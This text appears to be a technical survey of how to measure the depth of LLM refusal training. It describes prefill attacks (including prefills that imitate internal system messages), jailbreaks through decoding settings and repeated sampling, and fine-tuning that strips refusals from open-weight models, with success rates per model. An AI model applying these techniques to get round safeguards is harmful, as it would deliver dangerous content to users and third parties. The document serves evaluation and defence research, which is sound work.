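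The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7, about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, and more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (with its reasoning stage left empty). At least one strategy succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all models and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 base models already had high success rates after 115 plain requests, and prefilling often raised those rates above 90%. Comparisons between model families need some caution because DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits and most other models did not.

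Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were less robust. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, which is plausible. But they plotted size against the any-strategy rate, which is so close to its maximum for most models that any advantage of larger models could hardly have shown up. The best-strategy rate, or the rate for a weaker strategy, would be a fairer test.

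Success depended heavily on the kind of prefill. Averaged over six recent models, a prefill with a generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and one that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The most effective kind, which imitated an internal system message, succeeded on 73.7%. Prefills that disrupted the text, for instance by reversing it, did poorly. Testing with only the generic agreement would have made these models seem much firmer than testing with the imitation system message.

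### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its final answer, so a harmful opening can go at the start of either. Struppek and colleagues mainly put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking then typically wrote the harmful content in the reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code that anyone running the model could read. In a product that shows only the final answer, the same output would count as a recovery.

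Skipping the reasoning and prefilling the final answer also worked well on DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier Qwen3 models, though the answers were often less detailed. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly kept reasoning after the marker that was supposed to end it. The difference between the two prefill positions was largest for GPT-OSS.

| Model | Position of the prefill | Strategies | ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
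| GPT-OSS-120B | Start of the reasoning | Any of the 23 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Final answer, reasoning left empty | Any of the 23 | At least 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Start of the reasoning | One tailored to the model | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Start of the reasoning | Best of the 23 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Start of the reasoning | Any of the 23 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Start of the reasoning | One tailored to the model | 54.8 |
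| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Start of the reasoning, then cut short | One tailored to the model | 83.8 |

GPT-OSS's protection seems to depend on the model assessing the request in its reasoning, since it almost disappears when the reasoning is empty. But a single prefill modelled on how GPT-OSS usually assesses requests raised the attack success rate from 25% to 92.2%, so the low rate with generic prefills was largely because they were poorly suited to the model.

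Qwen3-Next Thinking may also be less firm than its 75% suggests. A version with its refusals removed from the weights gave harmful answers to only 78.2% of requests, even with five attempts at each. Although the two conditions allowed very different numbers of attempts, this result suggests that something other than refusal, such as missing knowledge or strict judging, lowers the rate.

An attack on the reasoning stage can also make the model's answers less accurate. With the reasoning left empty, most prefills lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, while the tailored prefill lowered it by 4.8 points. This loss may matter less for many of the harmful requests, which needed factual knowledge more than reasoning.

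### The Markov-chain account

The prefill test measures how well a model recovers but gives no target for how deep its training should go. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to derive one in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They model text generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. They define safety depth as a designated position in the training answers at which the model refuses, and treat it as a refusal state r of the chain.

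On this account, a model is safe if the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most some small ε, from any harmless state that could lead to one. Let Q hold the transition probabilities among those harmless states, Q_harm the probabilities of moving from them to harmful states, and p₀ the starting distribution. The chance of reaching harm is then

p₀ᵀ (I − Q)⁻¹ Q_harm **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. The middle term equals I + Q + Q² + …, which adds up the expected visits to each harmless state before the chain leaves them.

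The argument rests on two main assumptions. Refusal is absorbing, so a model that has begun to refuse never goes back to helping. And fine-tuning works by repeatedly adding a fixed matrix B to the transition probabilities, scaled by a learning rate α and by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks each update. In the form that Kao and colleagues use in their proof, the transition matrix after T steps is

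Q_T = Q₀ + α(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T)B.

The main theorem says that, if α is large enough and

T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1,

the chance of leaving a refusal state will be within δ of zero. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound requires 65 steps.

These are training steps, not tokens. A corollary defines the largest achievable depth as the highest-numbered refusal state that meets the conditions for a given α and T. This depth shows which states a training run can secure, but not how many tokens of harmful text a model should be able to recover from.

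The formula behind the bound can also give probabilities above 1. In an example from Kao and colleagues, the chance of staying in refusal starts at 0.7 and α is 0.081. After 65 steps, the formula gives a chance of about 1.5. They acknowledge that the entries grow out of range and say they rescale them in their numerical experiments. The condition on T ensures that the updates have nearly stopped, but not that the chance has settled at 1. For it to settle there in this example, α would have to be 0.03, but the theorem requires more than 0.08.

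The prefill test poses a more basic difficulty because the theorem concerns whether a model that is refusing continues to refuse, while the test measures whether a model that is helping starts to refuse. In the two-state example, training changes only the probabilities of leaving the refusal state. The probability of entering it stays at 0.2, so training doesn't make a model that is helping any more likely to start refusing.

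Real models only partly satisfy these assumptions. A language model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain if each state is the entire text in that window. But adding a token then normally leads to a new state, so the model can't stay in one refusal state as the small examples do. Grouping all refusing texts into a single state solves that problem, but the next step may then depend on more than the current state. The assumption about fine-tuning is less realistic still, because real training adjusts shared weights and no fixed matrix describes its effect on every text.

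The claim that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model that starts refusing will keep refusing, has more support. When Qi and colleagues forced aligned Llama-2 and Gemma models to start with a stock refusal, none of the answers was harmful. But Lyu and colleagues object that harmful text inserted after a long refusal can lead the model to continue with harmful content, which could not happen if refusal were absorbing.

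The paper's experiments support the training method but do not test whether fine-tuning or refusal behaves as the theory assumes. The first used an invented four-state chain, in which the chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 updates. It set γ to 1, a value that the theorem excludes and at which the bound is undefined. The second fine-tuned three small models on 100 harmful instructions. Rotating the order of phrases in the training answers raised Gemma 2B's average safety score to 0.61, compared with 0.46 for training on recovery examples and 0.35 for no alignment. A 1-billion-parameter model assigned the scores. A later version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports gains across six models.

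Young offers a definition closer to what the prefill test measures. A model is recoverable to depth T if, at every position up to T, it gives a probability of at least ε to the tokens that begin a refusal. This must hold for almost all prefixes drawn from a distribution Q that the tester chooses. Anyone who reports a depth therefore has to state which prefixes it covers.

Young's theory implies that, once a model's first few tokens have decided whether its answer is harmful, ordinary training makes it no more likely to recover than the base model. Adding a penalty for failing to recover would raise the log-odds of recovery at position t by μγ^(t−1), where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ here controls how fast it fades with position. If the base model recovers 1% of the time, μ is 4.6 and γ is 0.99, the trained model would recover about 50% of the time at the first position, 31% at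 the 20th and 5% at the 100th. Like Young's result on divergence, this calculation does not account for all positions sharing the same weights.

### Confounds in the prefill test

Increasing k lengthens the prefill, but it also reveals more of the harmful answer, names the topic more clearly and commits the model more firmly to the task. It leaves less for the continuation to add, so a judge who sees only the continuation may score it as less harmful even if it contains no refusal. These effects push ASR in opposite directions and could cancel out, leaving the curve flat. Testers could separate them by comparing prefills of equal length that reveal different amounts of the answer. The FAR.AI results on generic and topic-specific agreement suggest that content has a strong effect, although the study did not match those prefills for length.

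Lyu and colleagues propose a training method that does not fix k, the length of the harmful opening. For each request, they build several possible continuation states, measure how strongly the current model favours continuing the harm from each, and train on the one where it does so most. The same procedure could be used as a test, which would measure recovery from the worst state found. That is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve than average recovery over openings of a given length.

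Openings written by another model are also unnatural for the model under test. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own generations after instruction training. A model might therefore refuse to continue because the text looks foreign, yet continue a harmful answer it had begun itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may instead refuse because of the prefill's harmful content, without recognising that anyone has tampered with the text. A refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Resampling the openings from the model under test would remove most of the difference in style.

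Prefill results are also harder to interpret when the model was trained on similar prefills. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples kept ASR below 5% at all four lengths, but its training had included prefills of up to 100 tokens, and harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety training. Xie and colleagues, who train with prefills of 20 to 25 tokens and also suppress the model's internal refusal signal during training, argue that recovery examples alone are less effective against unseen attacks. *INSEP* (2026) sensibly trains on a pool of 86 openings and tests on others, but both sets contain openings that agree to help. A model could learn to distrust that kind of opening without getting better at refusing in general.

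Results from models that never trained on prefills are more informative. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment* appears not to use such training, since the paper suggests that some models may still need it. The method's success on three of five models is better evidence of generally robust refusal than a lower score from a model trained on prefills. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports how much prefilling raises ASR, because ordinary safety scores are close to saturation after alignment. By that measure, standard fine-tuning left most of the tested models more vulnerable to prefilling than a method that trains the model to take on a safe role. Reporting the increase also helps distinguish models that comply because of prefilling from those that already answered harmful requests without it.

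## Does refusal survive repeated sampling and different decoding settings?

In a prefill test, the tester supplies the harmful opening. Sampling can also produce one by chance, because a refusal is the most probable opening but not the only possible one. Each additional sample makes it more likely that a harmful opening will appear at least once. The probability per sample depends on the decoding settings, the rules used to choose each token from the model's probabilities.

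### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(w)^(1/T).

At a temperature of 1, a model might begin its answer with "I", the start of a refusal, 99% of the time and with "Here" 1% of the time. The chance of "Here" falls to 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 9.1% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

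Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1 leaves only "I", so the answer cannot begin with "Here". A top-k of 2 keeps both tokens, however unlikely the second one is. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "I" to 90.9%, below 0.95, so the same top-p now keeps "Here" as well.

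### What happens when the settings change

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that changing the decoding settings could be enough to get harmful answers from aligned open models. For each request, their method tries 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine top-k values from 1 to 500 and 20 top-p values. It draws one answer per setting and keeps the one an automatic scorer rates most unsafe. Qi and colleagues later ran the same test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with no system prompt. The attack success rate was 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on MaliciousInstruct, the dataset from the 2023 paper.

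Those figures combine the effect of unusual settings with the effect of many attempts. If the method varies one setting at a time, it draws 49 answers per request. If every answer had the same 1.6% chance of failure, regardless of request or setting, the ASR would be about 55%. Comparing the results with 49 answers drawn at one fixed setting would show how much varying the settings adds.

Newer models still lose some of their refusals at high temperatures. Recent sampling rules keep the text mostly coherent at temperatures that used to produce gibberish, by adapting their cutoff to how spread out the probabilities are. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 2.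 On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers to the refused prompts were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so a lost refusal is not always a harmful answer.

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the software first generates a greedy opening. If the opening looks like a refusal, the software returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples as usual. This raised the average from 91.9% to 98.3% without changing the weights. The decoding test therefore measures the whole system, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean deeper safety training.

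Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, searched for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to appear in random samples. Their tool spends up to ten minutes per prompt looking for a harmful answer whose probability is at least one ten-thousandth that of a typical answer of the same length. For Llama-3.1-8B at its default settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9), the tool found such an answer for 24.2% of 128 prompts. Under top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90%, even when k was 5.

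Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two rules work. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, top-p removes almost everything except the refusal tokens, while top-k always keeps a fixed number of alternatives. Researchers can therefore use top-p to measure how strongly training concentrates probability on refusal, and top-k to find out what the model would write if it started differently. The rate can still be low under top-k. After latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe while its internal activations are disturbed, the search succeeded on no prompts at default settings and on only 2.3% with k set to 5.

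For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful answer at Llama-3.1-8B's default settings but found one under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as support for a suggestion by Huang's group that safety training overfits to the default settings. The result could also arise because most of the alternatives allow more tokens than the defaults do, which would expose more harmful answers in any model, whatever settings its developers used in training. The search may also have missed harmful answers at the defaults, where it ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts and ruled out a harmful answer above the threshold for only eight.

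### How stable is a single answer?

Most safety benchmarks sample one answer per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a second answer to the same prompt would be judged differently. The study tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen sampled 20 answers per prompt, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

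The stability index is the share of answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers).

If 15 of a prompt's 20 answers are labelled as refusals, three as partial help and two as compliance, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, and says that a prompt "flips" when its answers do not all get the same label. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped across all 20 answers. The table gives the percentage that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature.

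| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

More flipping did not mean more harm. The full compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because some answers became too incoherent to help anyone. The index doesn't measure harm either, since a model that complies 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score. Many flips are also between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

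Flip rates also depend on the number of draws per prompt. If each answer to a prompt has a 2% chance of getting an unusual label, the prompt will flip about 10% of the time over five draws and about 33% over 20. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of draws per prompt.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89.3% falling below the 0.8 threshold, compared with none of the self-harm requests. Developers have probably given models a clearer rule about self-harm than about quoting a song, so some of the instability may reflect an unclear policy more than weakly embedded training.

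Larsen reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B misclassifies about 7.6% of prompts, meaning that its label differs from the majority label of the prompt's 20 answers, pooled across all four temperatures. This figure is one minus the average stability index, since the index is the chance that a randomly chosen answer carries the majority label. Within a single temperature, an answer disagreed with the majority of five for 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

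A majority label is also an odd standard for safety. If a model refuses 17 times and complies three times, the majority label is refusal, and a test that catches one of the three harmful answers counts as wrong. Sampling three to ten answers per prompt, as Larsen recommends, helps show what a model usually does, but that is far too few to find rare failures.

### Why answers can change at temperature 0

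Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random choice. Computers round the result of each addition, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing, so the total can vary slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

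Larsen found that all five temperature-0 answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the judge ran at temperature 1, it sometimes labeled identical answers differently. This happened for one of the 643 Llama prompts with identical answers and nine of the 154 Qwen prompts. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 50 of the 81. The 7.8% average is thus an upper limit on how often the models themselves changed their decision across these runs.

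### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each answer has the same chance p of being harmful and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% in ten draws and 69% in 115, the number of plain queries in the FAR.AI control condition. If p is 2.95%, 100 draws would still contain no harmful answer 5% of the time, so 100 clean draws only bring the 95% upper limit on p down to about 3%. After N clean draws the limit is about 3/N, so lowering it to 0.1% takes around 3,000.

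In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack applied. The table gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
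| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Which model looks safer can depend on the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at low sample counts, but to more requests after 1,000 samples per request. Repeated sampling also increases the chance that a judge's error affects the result. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer on 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a keyword check found at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase for every request under repeated sampling, but some of those answers were incoherent.

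The formula holds for one request at fixed settings, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many requests. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, 8.1% of sampled answers were no longer coherent refusals. If every prompt had that chance of failing, about 57% of prompts would lose a refusal at least once in ten draws. The highest observed share for any model was 38.2%. The gap is partly due to incoherent answers, which the ten-draw figure excludes, but probably mostly due to failures clustering on certain prompts. In the extreme case, 8.1% of prompts would fail every time and the rest never would, so extra draws would not increase the share of prompts that fail.

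Repeated attempts are not always independent either. If someone retries within one conversation, the earlier refusals stay in view and affect the next answer. Software that stores and reuses answers can turn 100 samples into copies of one, so *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) first verified that its samples were new. Users also rephrase their requests between attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A formula with a single p is of little use for predicting the results of a user who can change p that much by rewording.

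### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

The simplest way to use fewer samples is to stop when the estimated failure rate settles. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), that usually took about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This works for fairly common failures. But if a harmful answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, 95% of 50-sample runs will contain none, and the estimate will settle at zero.

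Importance sampling deals with rare failures by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues create this second model by shifting the original's internal activations away from refusal. They draw k answers from it and calculate

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(y) × P_original(y | x) / P_shifted(y | x),

where h(y) is 1 if the judge finds answer y harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the shifted model are harmful, and that each is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original would usually find nothing at all.

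The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That benchmark is rough for the rarest failures, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, where the method would be most useful. The method needs access to the weights, and it can miss a kind of harmful answer that the shifted model rarely writes.

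*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many draws a prompt will need before the first unsafe answer. If each draw has the same probability p of being unsafe, the average wait is 1/p draws. The prompts of greatest interest usually produce no unsafe answer within the sampling budget, so the tester knows only that the wait is longer than, say, ten draws. Ignoring this would make those prompts look safer or riskier than they are. Larsen's data have a similar gap. The median expected wait was two queries among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with any full compliance, but this excludes combinations whose failures were too rare to appear in 20 draws.

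### The resampled-prefix test

A model can do well under repeated sampling because it almost never starts a response badly or because it usually recovers when it does. The resampled-prefix test distinguishes these cases. The tester samples many short response openings from the model, keeps those that do not refuse, lets the model continue each one several times, and measures how often the result is harmful.

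Let N stand for a non-refusing opening and R for a refusing one. For any request,

P(harm) = P(N) × P(harm | N) + P(R) × P(harm | R).

If answers that open with a refusal almost never turn harmful, the harm rate is roughly the chance of a non-refusing opening multiplied by the chance of harm given that opening. Qi and colleagues similarly split the probability of a single harmful answer into its first token and the rest. The assumption about refusals still needs checking, because Lin and colleagues found that models often refuse at first and comply later in the same answer.

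Only P(harm | N), the probability of harm given a non-refusing opening, measures depth beyond the opening. Two hypothetical models have the same harm rate at their default settings, but their rates differ sharply when new settings make 40% of openings non-refusing.

| Model | P(N) at default | P(harm given N) | Harm rate at default | Harm rate when P(N) is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 50% | 1% | 20% |
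| B | 20% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

The values in the last column hold only if the new settings do not change P(harm | N). In practice, decoding settings also affect the continuation, so a tester should measure both factors at each setting.

This split affects how to interpret the main evidence that deeper training protects against changes in decoding. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, its ASR under varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. But half of the safety examples had no harmful opening and taught the model to refuse from the first token, so some of the gain could come from a lower P(N). Better recovery probably explains part of the gain, since the model also did well against prefills, but the decoding results alone cannot show how much.

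A tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of temperature-2 answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those, or roughly 21% of all answers, no longer matched any known refusal phrase. But 93.4% of sampled answers on the same benchmark were refusals, so most of the unfamiliar openings must have led to one. Many were probably refusals from the start, in unusual words. A phrase list would count them as non-refusing openings, which would raise P(N) and make the model look better at recovering than it is.

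The length of the opening matters for a similar reason. A one-token opening such as "I" could begin a refusal or an offer to help, but a 50-token opening may already contain the harmful content. Reporting the result at several lengths would show how early in a response refusal or compliance becomes fixed.

Resampled openings avoid the foreign style of an ordinary prefill. They also take little compute, because the tester can generate thousands of ten-token openings and complete only those that do not refuse. But pooling all the kept openings gives the most weight to the requests that most often produce non-refusing openings, and the model is likely to handle those requests worst. The tester should calculate P(N), the probability of a non-refusing opening, and P(harm | N) for each request and multiply them before averaging across requests, since the product of the two averages will not generally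 equal the overall harm rate.

### The average setting and the worst one

To estimate how much harm a product will cause, a developer needs the average over settings, weighted by how often people use each one. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights needs the worst case, because anyone who downloads them can choose the settings.

As with the prefill strategies in the FAR.AI study, the worst case can mean the single setting with the highest ASR across all requests or, as in the method of Huang's group, the worst setting for each request separately. Either way, taking the maximum can overstate the ASR because it also selects for lucky draws. If the true ASR were 2% at all 49 settings and the tester tried 330 requests at each, the highest observed rate would probably be nearly 4%. Sampling new answers at the chosen setting corrects this when one setting is used for all requests.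 When the worst setting is chosen separately for each request, the tester has to resample each request at its own chosen setting, or compare the original result with an equal number of draws at the default setting.

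## How much fine-tuning does it take to remove refusals?

Prefilling and resampling leave a model's weights unchanged, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can also train the model further. The fine-tuning budget measures how much training it takes to remove its refusals.

### Defining the budget

Let H(t) be the attack success rate after t units of further training, and U(t) the model's score on a test of general ability. For a harmfulness threshold φ and an ability floor u, the budget is

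B(φ, u) = the smallest t at which H(t) ≥ φ and U(t) ≥ u × U(0).

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls resistance strong if harmfulness never passes a threshold φ, however long the training lasts, and weak if passing φ takes more training than the attacker has the resources to run. *Representation Noising* (2024) uses the same framework and defines the defence's goal as maximising the minimum number of training steps needed to pass φ.

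The tester has to choose the harmfulness threshold, φ. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives a strict option, which is the safety-trained model's harmfulness before any attack, and a lenient one, which is the level an undefended model reaches after a successful attack. However, the paper doesn't count staying below the lenient threshold as a real defence.

The capability floor is needed because heavy training can produce a model that agrees to every request but can no longer help competently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. When they allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no floor, some models scored as very harmful after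 losing much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 20% of them correctly, a 10% relative loss is only 2 percentage points, while the standard error of its score is about 1.7 points. Whether an attack on a weak model counts can therefore depend on chance.

A model may also need a lot of fine-tuning to lose its refusals because it is slow to learn anything. One control is to train it on a harmless task and check that it learns about as fast as a comparable model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this property trainability and treats it as optional, which makes sense for a defence. A measure of depth needs the control, because otherwise a model that resists all training would appear to have deeply embedded refusals.

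### A worked example: Llama-2-7B-Chat

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per step. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Between steps 2 and 4 it rose by 27 points per step, so a straight line between those measurements reaches 50% at

2 + (50 − 22.4) / 27 ≈ 3.0 steps.

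At 64 examples per step, that is about 190 examples, counting repeats. The same method gives the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach other thresholds.

| ASR threshold | Steps | Example presentations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 52 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 113 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 193 |
| 68.6% (the base model's rate) | 3.7 | 238 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 296 |
| 90% | Not reached | Not reached |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 80% makes the budget almost six times as large. Setting it at the model's own starting rate of 1.5% would give a budget of zero. The base model's rate is a more natural choice, because a fine-tuned model that exceeds it is more harmful than a model with no safety training. Llama-2 exceeded that rate before the fourth step.

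These figures are approximate. Training moves in whole steps, and the measurements show only that the ASR crossed 50% between steps 2 and 4. The number of presentations also assumes full batches of 64. If each pass through the 100 examples ends with a batch of 36, three steps use 164 presentations instead of 192. The calculation also leaves out the ability floor, though six steps are unlikely to have pushed the model below it.

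The estimated budget is most reliable when the ASR threshold is on the steep part of the curve. With 330 requests, the standard error of an ASR near 50% is about 2.8 points, but the curve is so steep there that the budget is uncertain by only a tenth of a step. Near 85%, the standard error is about 2 points, but the curve rises by less than 6 points per step, so the budget is uncertain by about a third of a step.

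Qi and colleagues looked at each output position separately to explain why so little fine-tuning is needed to remove refusals. The aligned model's training loss on the harmful answers was highest at the first few tokens, as was the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the weights. After a few training steps, the model's predictions had changed most at those positions.

One test of this explanation repeated the attack with a training objective that penalised large changes to the first five tokens and only weakly constrained the rest. After training, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Llama-2, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.9% for Gemma, compared with 81.6%. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing how answers begin. The penalty doesn't make the weights any safer, because an attacker who has them can leave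 it out.

### Steps, examples, compute and money

Papers report fine-tuning budgets in several units. If a tester attacks every model with the same data and batch size, steps and presentations differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the models identically. The rankings can differ if the tester tunes the attack to each model. In the invented example below, each training example has 500 tokens, and compute follows the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

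| Model | Batch size | Steps | Unique examples | Presentations | Compute (10¹⁶ operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 100 | 400 | 800 | 1.7 |
| B, 7 billion parameters | 64 | 20 | 100 | 1,280 | 2.7 |
| C, 70 billion parameters | 16 | 10 | 160 | 160 | 3.4 |

Model A's refusals look hardest to remove when measured by steps or unique examples, model B's when measured by example presentations, and model C's when measured by compute. Removing refusals from C takes the fewest steps, but each presentation takes ten times as much compute because the model is ten times as large.

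The same thing happens with real attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained without certain biological knowledge, compares its fine-tuning attacks with ten earlier sets. All were attempts to extract dual-use biological information, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses, from models with at least a billion parameters. Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Tamirisa and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps with batches of up to 128 examples. The table adds studies by Deeb and Roger, Muhamed and colleagues, and Che and colleagues. The last column multiplies the largest batch by the largest number of steps.

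| Study | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |

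Łucki and colleagues rank second among these six studies by steps but fifth by presentations. The number of presentations is an upper limit because it multiplies a study's largest batch size by its longest run, which may come from different experiments. Some runs also continued well after the attack had succeeded, so both figures can overstate how much fine-tuning the models withstood. Four of the eleven studies, including O'Brien and colleagues' own, tested no more than 20 steps.

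 The four short ones are by Che, Fan, Hu and Sheshadri, each with colleagues.

The number of unique examples measures how much harmful data an attacker has to find, compute measures how much hardware the attack needs, and money combines the two but changes with prices. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for little extra money, and that good data may be the real bottleneck. Their training text came from a biological, chemical and cybersecurity dataset that cost more than $200,000 to create, including its tests. Data is a much lower barrier to removing refusals, since 100 examples were enough for Llama-2.

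### When a model never reaches the threshold

The attack success rate on Llama-2 finished at 88.9%, so the tester can't say how much fine-tuning this attack needs to reach a 90% threshold, only that it needs more than the run used.

If neither of two models reaches the threshold within 500 steps, the test can't rank them. Recording both budgets as 500 would also bias any average downwards. The median across several models is safer, provided more than half reached the threshold.

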